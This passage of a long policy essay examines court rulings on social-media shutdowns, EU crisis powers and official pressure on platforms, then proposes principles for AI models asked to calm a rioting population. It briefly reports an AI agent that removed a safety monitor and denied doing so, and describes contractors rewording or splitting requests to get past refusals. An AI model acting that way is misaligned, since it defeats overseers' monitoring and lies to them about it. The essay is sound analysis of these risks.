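2. No technical alternative that would do less harm to people's rights is immediately available.
3. The block lasts only as long as it takes to find and introduce such an alternative.

The judges found that the unrest in New Caledonia met the first condition because people had died, rioters had destroyed public buildings and prisoners had mutinied. They also found that TikTok's algorithms were spreading calls to violence very quickly and that no milder measure was ready. But the block failed the third condition. The full ruling, the Conseil d'État's *N° 494511* (2025), explains that the prime minister had tied the block to the continuing disorder, with no end date and no commitment to lift it if a milder measure, such as switching off some of TikTok's functions, became possible.

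This condition is stricter than it looks. If TikTok could turn off live video in Port Ansel within six hours, a block would have to end after six hours, even if the unrest continued.

The first condition is much weaker in practice. The judges accepted the prime minister's view that TikTok was likely to make things worse. They did not discuss whether blocking it would reduce the violence, although the block could hardly be indispensable if it didn't work.

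Marie Laur argues in Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) that the court weakened the separation of powers by letting the government add to its own emergency powers. Parliament had already decided which emergency powers the government should have, and had limited this one to terrorism. The judges answered a similar objection by saying that the doctrine was well established and therefore predictable enough to count as law. Laur finds that far-fetched because governments had rarely used it since the Second World War.

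The judgment also came too late to shorten the two weeks that people in Nouméa spent without TikTok. The court had earlier refused to treat the case as urgent, so it ruled about ten months after the block ended. It annulled the decision to block TikTok and awarded the three sets of applicants €3,000 each towards their costs.

The doctrine has some merit, because no parliament can foresee every emergency, and judges who admit that exceptions happen can at least set conditions for them. *Frankrike förberedde att släcka sociala medier* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that the French government did plan a twelve-hour limit when it prepared its next block, for 24 October 2026.

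Even so, that plan might have failed in court. The government had also asked platforms about switching off live video and location features. If the platforms could have done that in time, a full block would have been hard to justify.

The argument over paperwork was at least as important. Alexandersson reports that the phone operators demanded a formal decision, while the government thought it could send each operator individual instructions without publishing anything in the official gazette. Publication matters because people can't challenge an order they don't know exists.

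A state of emergency would not have let the French government block platforms, because the 1955 law mainly allows measures against individuals (Boero, 2026, *Après les violents pillages, pourquoi l’état d’urgence ne permettrait pas de bloquer*). The government therefore asked Parliament for a standing power to block them. Under the version the Senate adopted, platforms can be blocked or delisted if they don't remove calls to violence within 24 hours, instead of the one hour first proposed (Journal du Net, 2026, *Le Sénat adopte le retrait sous 24 heures des contenus*). Left-wing senators called it an authoritarian drift (Clavier, 2026, *« Dérive autoritaire »*). The Senate still passed the whole bill by a large majority, including a provision that makes participants in violent gatherings liable for damage (David, 2026, *Le Sénat adopte le projet de loi « casseurs-payeurs » après l’avoir largement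 durci*).

A statute would resolve Laur's complaint about bypassing Parliament, but an administrative authority, not a judge, would still make the decision. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with similar deadlines, partly because its one-hour deadline left companies no time to get a ruling before they had to comply. A 24-hour deadline leaves time for a judge to rule, but it is too long for a post that names a building and a time three hours away.

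### Winning in court and losing the connection

India's Supreme Court set limits on shutdowns five years before the French ruling. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, had challenged the shutdown that began in Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020 the court ruled that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely, that a shutdown must be proportionate, and that officials must publish their orders so that people can contest them. The court told the government to review its orders rather than restoring the connection itself, and high-speed mobile data returned to Kashmir only in February 2021.

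Many officials have ignored the judgment. In 2023 Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation found that 18 Indian states had shut down the internet in the previous three years and that 11 of them had not published their orders. A committee must review each shutdown, but its members are all senior officials of the government that ordered it.

The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has ruled against several governments for restricting internet access. In 2020 it found that Togo had cut the internet unlawfully during protests in 2017, because no national law allowed it, and ordered Togo to make sure this did not happen again. Togo slowed the internet for two months in 2025. The court also ruled against Nigeria for a seven-month ban on Twitter, and against Senegal for shutdowns in 2023.

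These judgments help lawyers bringing the next case, but a fine or a reprimand three years later is unlikely to deter a government that thinks it is about to fall. The Nigerian case suggests that courts would do better to act early. Within weeks of the ban, the ECOWAS Court issued an interim order forbidding the government to prosecute people who kept using Twitter. Judges in many countries already approve search warrants at night, so they could review shutdown orders at night too.

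### The European Union's crisis power

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission intervene when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must first recommend action. The Commission can then require the largest platforms to assess whether their services are contributing to the threat, take proportionate measures of their own choosing, and report back. The requirement lasts up to three months and can be extended once by three more. The Commission must publish its decision.

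This procedure is more careful than sending an unpublished letter to phone operators, and the Commission is rarely the target of a national protest. But a riot in Port Ansel would be too local to qualify, and a board of regulators from 27 countries could easily fail to finish its discussions before a riot ended.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 in any crisis. On 19 October 2026, after the first weekend of rioting in France, it called for peaceful protest to be protected, left policing to France and pointed to the largest platforms' ordinary duty to assess risks, according to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement* (2026).

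The European Commission is not neutral just because it is removed from the unrest. After riots in France in 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for digital policy, said that platforms which failed to remove calls for revolt could face a ban. Dozens of civil society groups objected. But under the Digital Services Act, only a court can order a temporary block on a platform for breaking the Act's rules, and only if regulators have already tried other measures and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

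### When does a request become a threat?

American law has dealt most directly with informal pressure. The Supreme Court lets officials try to persuade a company to suppress speech, but not coerce it into doing so.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it after a school shooting. She had allegedly hinted to one insurer that she would overlook its unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. American courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

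By those standards, India's October 2026 advisory to Meta looks a lot like coercion. The ministry that sent it regulates Meta, told the company to act immediately and report back, and had warned it in July, over a different issue, that it could lose its legal protection. The British emails of 2024 are a less clear case, because the unit that sent them could not punish anyone, though Ofcom would soon be able to.

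The rule is hard to enforce. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court threw out the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused any particular restriction, since the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' messages.

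That reasoning makes demotion almost impossible to challenge. Someone whose video of a police beating got only 400 views would have to prove that the platform demoted it, that an official asked for the demotion, and that the platform would not have demoted it anyway. The evidence is in the company's records and the government's emails. Requiring both to keep a dated record of every request would help that person more than the right to sue.

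Even plaintiffs with good evidence can recover nothing. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal censorship. That October his attorney general, Pam Bondi, said her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple removed it. She argued that the app put agents in danger, and officials said that a man who had shot at an immigration office in Dallas had searched for such apps. The developer compared the app to warning drivers about speed traps, and sued. Both sides have a point about the risks, but a demand from the country's chief law enforcement officer is clearly more than a suggestion.

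### Seven people on the telephone

On Saturday night, a platform could receive requests about Port Ansel from many different people.

| Who asks | What gives them standing | What they lack | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government with a published order | A mandate, and a law that people can read and challenge | Distance from the dispute | A judge's ruling within hours, and an end date |
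| Police | A duty to protect people, and knowledge of threats | Neutrality about complaints against them | A log that an independent inspector reads |
| Unelected or emergency regime | Perhaps control of rescue services | Consent, and courts that can refuse it | Confirmation from someone it doesn't control |
| Platform acting alone | Control of the feed, and speed | Any mandate from the people affected | Published rules, notices, appeals and outside audits |
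| Party, company or wealthy individual | The same right to speak as anyone | Authority over what others see | Nothing, except when reporting a threat |
| Humanitarian body or local mediators | Trust, and local knowledge | Legal power, and sometimes independence | Open funding, public corrections and members from each side |
| Users, for their own feeds | Their own consent | Authority over anyone else's feed | A clear switch, and official warnings that always get through |

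**An elected government** has the strongest claim when it names a specific post and the law that post breaks. European rules already require this when an official orders a platform to act against illegal content. The order must identify the authority, the legal basis, the reasons, the exact location of the content and the ways to appeal, none of which appear in a general request to help calm a city.

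An election win gives a government a weaker claim to ask AI systems to help calm unrest when the people affected had little say in the result. New Caledonia has about 0.4% of France's population, so its residents had little power to vote out the government that blocked TikTok there. The claim is also weak when people are protesting about whether an election was fair. In such cases, a judge's approval of the request matters more than the government's majority.

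Judges can review these requests if there are few of them, but court review is not credible for millions. If officials in Port Ansel flag 40 posts in a night and each takes ten minutes, one judge can review them all in less than seven hours. The platform could take down the most urgent posts at once and restore them by morning if the judge disagreed. In India, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in the first half of 2026, or about 30,000 a day. One ruling could cover many copies of the same post, but reviewing each item for ten minutes would take more than 600 judges working eight hours every day.

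**The police** often know first that a threat is real, so a platform should answer their calls quickly. But officers have a conflict of interest when they report a film of a colleague hitting a marcher. A platform could accept police reports about threats to people but send any about police conduct to an independent complaints body. Some posts both show police conduct and put someone at risk, such as a film of a beating that also gives the officer's home address. The platform could ask the author to remove only the address.

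**An emergency regime** may have no mandate at all, since a junta that has just seized power can declare an emergency as easily as a parliament can. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend some rights, including free expression and assembly, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. If Myanmar's army warns a platform that a mob is heading for a village, the villagers have a right to life regardless of who gave the warning. The platform should check with monks, aid workers or journalists nearby and act if they confirm the warning, but it should not give the army the names of the people posting.

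Refusing such a regime can endanger a company's local staff. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app linked to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. A company that can't protect its local staff will find it very hard to refuse the government.

**A platform acting alone** has a legal right to arrange its feed, at least in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a platform's choices about its main feed to a newspaper's editing. This right protects the company from the government but gives the people of Port Ansel no say in what the company does to them.

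**A political party, company or rich individual** can buy an advertisement appealing for peace, and should label it. A supermarket can report a post that urges people to loot it, as any victim could. None of them may legitimately ask for a change in what everyone else sees. A platform's owner can order such a change without asking anyone. In 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted the posts of its owner, Elon Musk, by a factor of 1,000 after one of his posts got fewer views than one by President Biden. A log of every change to the ranking, open to outside auditors, would at least make such changes harder to hide.

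**Humanitarian bodies and local mediators** usually have the least to gain from silence, but they can be wrong, and some need the government's permission to work. Platforms may also keep them waiting, though they would probably answer a mayor sooner. Internews, a charity that supports local media, found in 2023 that some of the local groups Meta had recruited to report dangerous posts waited months for an answer, even about urgent threats.

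Requests from **users themselves** raise the fewest objections, because users agree to the change and can undo it. EU law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling. A calmer feed would suit a frightened resident who has seen the same beating thirty times, but it would not stop the arsonists, who are unlikely to choose it. If the platform turned the calmer feed on by default, most people would probably leave it on without ever having chosen it.

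### Should anyone hold this power?

Some critics think nobody should be able to calm the feeds of a city's residents, however good the safeguards. A setting that does this will still be there after the next election, when someone worse may control it. Courts have mostly ruled long after the damage was done, and there is little evidence that calming a feed prevents violence. On this view, platforms should remove unlawful posts one at a time and otherwise leave the feed alone, so that nobody has to trust the mayor, the police or a platform owner such as Elon Musk to adjust it.

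Defenders of a regulated power reply that no feed is neutral, so if governments may not ask for changes, an executive nobody in Port Ansel elected will decide what the city sees. Removing posts one at a time may also be too slow when people are reporting 7,000 an hour.

The critics have a good answer to the first point. If the ordinary ranking makes cities angrier, a parliament can publicly regulate it with rules that apply all year and to every political side, without creating a special setting for riots. Their answer to the second is weaker, because a permanent rule will not clear a backlog of threats on the night of a riot. That is an argument for more moderators and brief limits on probable threats, but not for letting an official change what people see in order to alter a city's mood.

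Setting the rules before unrest begins can limit the conflict of interest. Port Ansel's council could decide in January, after a public debate, what officials may request during a riot. Neither the mayor nor his opponents would know which side would need those rules in June, so both would have a reason to make them fair. This would work less well in a city where the same minority does most of the protesting, because everyone voting in January would already know whose protests the rules would affect.

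## What principles should an AI follow when asked to calm a population?

Port Ansel's council can decide in January what officials may request during a riot, but not how an AI model will respond. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules for their models or for the people who use them. None appears to have written a rule specifically for unrest, so a model has to rely on general rules about manipulation, honesty and power.

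### What the developers have published

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that quietly steered the residents of Port Ansel towards staying at home would weaken that ability, even if staying at home was good advice.

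The Spec also ranks instructions, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains. The "root" rules come first, and nothing written in a conversation can override them. OpenAI's own settings come next, followed by instructions from the developer (the business or agency that builds a service on the model) and then the user's. If the mayor's office builds an information line on one of OpenAI's models, the office is the developer and the residents are the users, so the office's instructions outrank the residents' unless a higher rule forbids what the office asks.

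Some higher rules would protect the residents. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using the company's models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the latest revision with an earlier text and found these prohibitions unchanged. The 2025 version also had a root rule against content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, though it allowed political persuasion for a general audience. Under that rule, a model could write a speech urging all of Port Ansel to stay at home, but not messages that exploited immigrant parents' fear of deportation to keep them away from the march.

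In 2025 OpenAI committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to disclosing significant changes it makes because of local laws, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged businesses that build on its models to do the same but did not require it, reasoning that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out to competitors. Competition may protect people who use shopping assistants, but a city has only one official information line during a riot, so residents can't switch to a competitor.

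*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in its current form in January 2026, generally favors good judgment over strict rules for the company's model, Claude. But it says firm rules make more sense when mistakes are very costly, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate it. A riot meets all three conditions because people could die, the model can't see the street, and an official who wants the square empty has an incentive to keep rewording the request until the model agrees.

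The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, "just as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). That would cover a general who wanted help hiding a coup. It is less clear that it covers the mayor of Port Ansel, who won an election and only wants people to talk about something other than the deaths in custody.

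Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers, is more specific. The version that took effect in September 2025 bars them from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. It leaves open whether removing a threat to burn a building counts as censorship. If so, the police could not use Claude to find the post with the address.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, updated in December 2024, bans deceptive claims about government or democratic processes and bans passing off AI-generated content as entirely human work in order to deceive. But Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and a ministry would surely argue that ending a riot is such a benefit.

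Models do not always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's rules, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, but *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI still acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. Constantin adds that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

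Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Unrest produces many difficult cases. The Spec's rules on manipulation have mattered more since April 2025, when OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its separate safety framework, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

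### Obey, refuse, or only add?

Some people think an AI should obey any lawful authority. A mayor, unlike a model, answers to voters and courts, and may have information the model can't get, such as what the police found in a suspect's car. OpenAI makes a related point in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

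But "lawful" is too broad a standard. Many governments can lawfully order a blackout, and a junta can quickly write whatever law it needs. A model that obeyed every lawful order would tell people that a protest had ended just because an official wanted them to think so. OpenAI does not require its models to obey every lawful order either, since its root rules apply no matter who is asking.

The opposite position is that an AI should refuse all requests to calm a population. This rule is predictable, and no official can get round it by describing an emergency. It also prevents a company from agreeing to a harmless request and then to a slightly worse one each month. But it would abandon the families in the Port Ansel flats and leave a resident who reads only Somali with nothing but the rumour. In early 2025 OpenAI described refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according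 to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. That is often an exaggeration, but an assistant that won't say whether the student is alive does help the rumour spread.

A third position allows an AI to add true information but never to hide anyone's speech. This is much more attractive because an unnecessary message usually does less harm than a missing one, and people can read the added message and disagree with it. The best-documented efforts to correct rumours, such as Una Hakika in Kenya, worked this way.

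It would still leave the address of the flats and the time of the attack online. It would also allow 2,000 accurate updates from the mayor's office about road closures to bury the call for an inquiry, just as Zhanggong's patriotic posts could bury complaints.

So the third position needs an exception for threats and incitement, and a limit on how much an authority can add.

### Eight principles

The middle column below lists existing rules and legal standards that support each principle. The last column contains proposals that go beyond them.

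| Principle | Existing support | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Say only what is true | OpenAI's and Anthropic's honesty rules | Give the source and time of each fact, and don't leave out facts that would change what a reader does |
| Do not pose as citizens | Google's ban on passing off AI content as human | Applies even when every message is true |
| Act against incitement, and not against a mood, topic or side | Human-rights law, and OpenAI's red line on civic participation | Test each rule by swapping the two sides |
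| Apply the same rule to officials | Equality before the law | Includes posts by whoever made the request |
| Keep safety information and evidence of abuses visible | OpenAI's promise about safety-critical information in its own products | Covers every service, and film of violence by anyone |
| Use the mildest measure that works, with an end date | The legal tests of necessity and proportionality | The measure stops automatically unless somebody renews it |
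| Disclose the measure and log it | OpenAI's promise to disclose significant changes for local laws | An immediate public notice, and a full log for an outside auditor |
| Require independent authorisation and allow appeals | Review by courts and regulators in some countries | Approval comes first for broad measures, and within hours for urgent threats |

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human-rights law. That would help here, because appeals to "harm" and "care" can justify almost anything during a riot, and the legal test of necessity is much stricter.

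A quick way to check a rule for bias is to swap the sides. Suppose the police ask a platform to demote posts that "could inflame feelings against officers". The platform should ask whether the police would accept the same rule for posts that could inflame feelings against marchers. If they wouldn't, the rule protects one side.

A rule can pass this test and still affect one side more than the other. For example, a rule that demotes all film of violence applies the same standard to everyone. But if residents post 80 films of officers hitting marchers and 20 of marchers hitting officers, the rule demotes four times as much evidence against the police as against the marchers. The principles therefore include a separate protection for evidence of abuses.

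A platform can disclose a measure without telling arsonists how to avoid it. It can announce that it is limiting threats against people in Port Ansel from nine on Saturday until nine on Tuesday without publishing the words its software looks for. It can give the auditor those details immediately and publish them a month later. Arsonists would learn from the announcement that the platform removes threats, but they could already have guessed that.

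The appeals are mainly for people whose posts a platform demotes by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticises Anthropic for giving Claude's users no rights or safeguards, and no procedure for settling conflicts between the constitution's aims. An appeal from a chatbot conversation would have to work differently, because there is no post to restore. A user who got a false answer about a closed bridge needs a quick way to report the error, so that the next person gets the right answer.

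The principles can conflict. When a threat names a place and a time, the review has to come afterwards, because the families in the flats may not have time to wait for approval. Keeping safety information visible can help the arsonists, so the authorities may need to send an evacuation route only to residents. They can keep the route off the public feed without lying, but publishing a false route to mislead the arsonists would be a lie and could send a family into danger.

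### Rumour corrections in six languages

The city's information office asks an AI to correct the rumour about the student in the six languages most spoken in Port Ansel. An AI should help, but it should check what the office wants to correct.

The hospital has confirmed that the student is alive and has a broken arm, but nobody has yet established how he broke it. The office's draft reads "Reports of police violence against a student are false", which claims more than anyone knows. A better version would be: "The student is alive. He is in Port Ansel hospital with a broken arm. The hospital confirmed this at 8.10 p.m." If the office also wants to call rumours of deaths in custody untrue, the AI should refuse to include that claim, because two people died in that police station last year.

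Translation can also introduce mistakes. If each of the six translations has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A speaker of each language should check that translation before it goes out. If the office can't find a Somali speaker at nine in the evening, the AI could translate the Somali version back into English and compare it with the original, but this is a weaker check because the same model may make the same mistake in both directions.

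All six versions should contain the same facts. If the Somali version adds a paragraph asking young men to stay at home and the English one doesn't, the office has begun treating one community as the problem. Each version should carry the city's name. If the office corrects a version, it should keep the old one public.

### A hostel's address

Suppose a platform asks an AI to help it demote posts that give the address of a hostel for asylum seekers and call on people to burn it. The demotion would last 72 hours. The AI should agree, because the platform has named a specific danger and set an end date, but it should suggest two changes.

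The platform should remove the clear threats instead of demoting them. Anyone with the link can still open a demoted post, and the men planning the attack can share links. It should also save copies of the threats for investigators and alert the hostel and the police.

The 72-hour limit should apply to the emergency setting that limits uncertain posts before a person has checked them, rather than to the restriction on each post. A call to burn down a hostel, for example, should stay restricted after the 72 hours are over.

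Suppose 400 posts mention the address. Forty call for burning the hostel, and 300 warn the residents, condemn the plan or report on it. The model can't tell what the other 60 mean. A search for the address alone would catch all 400 and cut off most of the warnings, so the model should look for the address together with a call to attack. The platform can limit the 60 unclear posts while moderators check them. If moderators handle 1,000 posts an hour and put these first, that would take less than four minutes.

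The same rule has to apply to a city councillor with a verified account. If anything, a councillor's call to burn the hostel is more dangerous, because some people will take it as permission.

### A protest that has not ended

A ministry uses an AI assistant to answer the public's questions. One evening, while thousands of people are still protesting in the main square, the ministry instructs the assistant to tell anyone who asks that the protest is over.

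An AI that knows this should refuse to give the false answer, even if the ministry hopes it will keep people safe. A father who believes it might drive through the square to collect his daughter and meet a line of riot police. Protesters' families might also stop looking for people who are in danger.

The ministry can achieve some of what it wants honestly. If it plans to clear the square at eight, the assistant can say so and list the open exits. It can also report that the ministry has declared the protest over, as long as it adds that people were still in the square at last confirmation. If the ministry forbids even that, the assistant should say that it can't give reliable information about the protest and suggest checking elsewhere, so that the user at least knows something is missing.

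In the harder and more likely case, the assistant has no live reports, only the ministry's instruction and a user's question. It should then tell the user that the ministry has announced the end of the protest, but that the assistant has not been able to confirm this. The caveat may annoy the ministry if the announcement is true, but the assistant can drop it as soon as an independent source confirms the announcement.

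### Five thousand invented neighbours

A contractor asks an AI to invent 5,000 residents of Port Ansel, with names, jobs and photographs, who will urge calm in the local groups. They would write things like "I'm angry too, but let's not hurt anyone tonight."

An AI should refuse this request, although it is the most tempting of the four. The messages contain good advice and no dangerous falsehoods, and 5,000 disapproving neighbours might give courage to onlookers who dislike the violence but think they are alone. Some onlookers may have been in that position during the English riots of 2024.

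But the neighbours don't exist, and their number is what would persuade people. If 200 real residents were also urging calm, 96% of the voices would be fake. A shopkeeper who confronted a mob because he believed his neighbours would support him could find himself alone. Residents who discovered the deception would also have reason to doubt the 200 real people.

The AI could instead help the contractor honestly, by drafting an appeal for real residents to edit and sign, or by helping a mosque and a police families' association write a joint statement. If the contractor recruits those residents, they should disclose that in their posts.

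Contractors who expect a refusal will describe the job as something else, such as a training exercise. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz reports it, an AI agent should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. An agent with access to live accounts should therefore assume that real people will read its posts. The exception is a weakness, because a dishonest contractor can also give that instruction. For a genuine exercise, the agent could write the posts on a closed system and label each one.

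Under another new note in the Spec, the model should not get round restrictions by delegating. This matters when one agent directs many others, since an agent that refuses to invent neighbours shouldn't have another agent do it.

### When should a person decide?

An AI often can't tell who is asking. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers with emergency requests. Someone could just as easily pose as Port Ansel's police to get a video of a beating hidden. A platform should confirm such requests by calling a number it already has on file, never one given in the request.

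An AI also can't always tell how people will use its work. In 2025 OpenAI instructed its models to classify users' text on request, and gave content moderation as a legitimate purpose. That makes sense, because a model has to read threats to find them. But the instruction "Label posts that criticise the police" might come from a researcher studying trust or from an officer making a list of critics. The contractor could also ask for the neighbours in 250 batches of 20, each supposedly for a different community newsletter. No single conversation would reveal the plan, so the company that runs the model has to look for patterns across an account's conversations.

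An AI should pass the decision to a person in at least these situations:

- the measure would hide lawful posts or change what a large number of people see;
- the request concerns criticism of the person or organisation making it;
- the AI can't confirm a fact, and a mistake could get someone hurt;
- two of its rules conflict and nobody has decided in advance which comes first.

The person should not be the one who made the request. A moderator who speaks the language is enough for an unclear threat, but for a change to the whole city's feed, the person should be independent of both the platform and the mayor.

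Human approval also has to be a real decision. If a moderator approves 300 of the AI's recommendations in an hour, each one gets 12 seconds. That may be enough to recognise a call to burn a building, but not to decide whether a video shows a beating or a lawful arrest.

An AI needs a default to follow while it waits for an answer. In 2025 OpenAI told its models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That is usually sensible, but in a riot it would leave a target's address online. The default should therefore depend on the danger. If a post appears to name a target and a time, a platform should limit it until someone checks it, and leave everything else alone. A chatbot that is waiting for confirmation should say what it knows and what it doesn't.

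### Is a refusal a veto?

Nobody in Port Ansel elected the AI or the company that trained it. If the mayor asks for something that his country's law allows and a model built in California refuses, the company has overruled an elected official. Refusing can also shape what people see, because if a platform depends on that one model to find threats, the threats stay online. This objection is strongest when a few companies supply the models that every platform and city office uses.

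Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Anthropic's talk of a constitution and of virtue risks obscuring who has power over the model's behaviour. A soldier who won't fire on protesters makes his own choice and may go to prison for it. Claude refuses at least partly because Anthropic trained it to, and Anthropic should answer for the refusal.

Refusing to do something is different from preventing it. If an AI won't invent 5,000 neighbours, the mayor loses one tool but can still speak on television, publish an appeal or knock on doors. Similarly, a human speechwriter who refuses to write a lie for the mayor has not censored him. Hiding the marchers' posts, however, would take away their audience.

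The comparison with a speechwriter fails if every speechwriter in the country follows the same employer's rules. A company should therefore keep its model's refusals few and narrow, and publish them before any crisis. The model should say openly when it is refusing, and never pretend to cooperate while deliberately doing the job badly. 日本時事新聞 describes a new root rule in OpenAI's October 2026 revision that supports this approach. Under the rule, models must not hide relevant information from the people responsible for overseeing them or obstruct correction, and should raise disagreements through proper channels. An AI can decline to write the ministry's false answer and still let its operators inspect it, change it or switch it off.

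That leaves the company with a lot of power. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as, in practice, a tool for training the model, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. So residents of Port Ansel couldn't rely on it in court. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly. He is probably right, but a rule that protects protesters in January could then be gone by June if a government put enough pressure on the company.

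A legislature could fix some of this by writing the most important refusals into law. For example, it could ban governments from using AI to impersonate citizens and require platforms to log every official request. The AI would then be following rules that elected representatives had made and voters could change.

Calling an AI's refusal a "veto" also overstates its power, because the contractor can download a capable model with open weights, which anyone can run on their own computers, and remove its restrictions. Refusals by the large companies will stop careless requests and make determined ones slower and more expensive, but they won't protect Port Ansel from a ministry with its own engineers.
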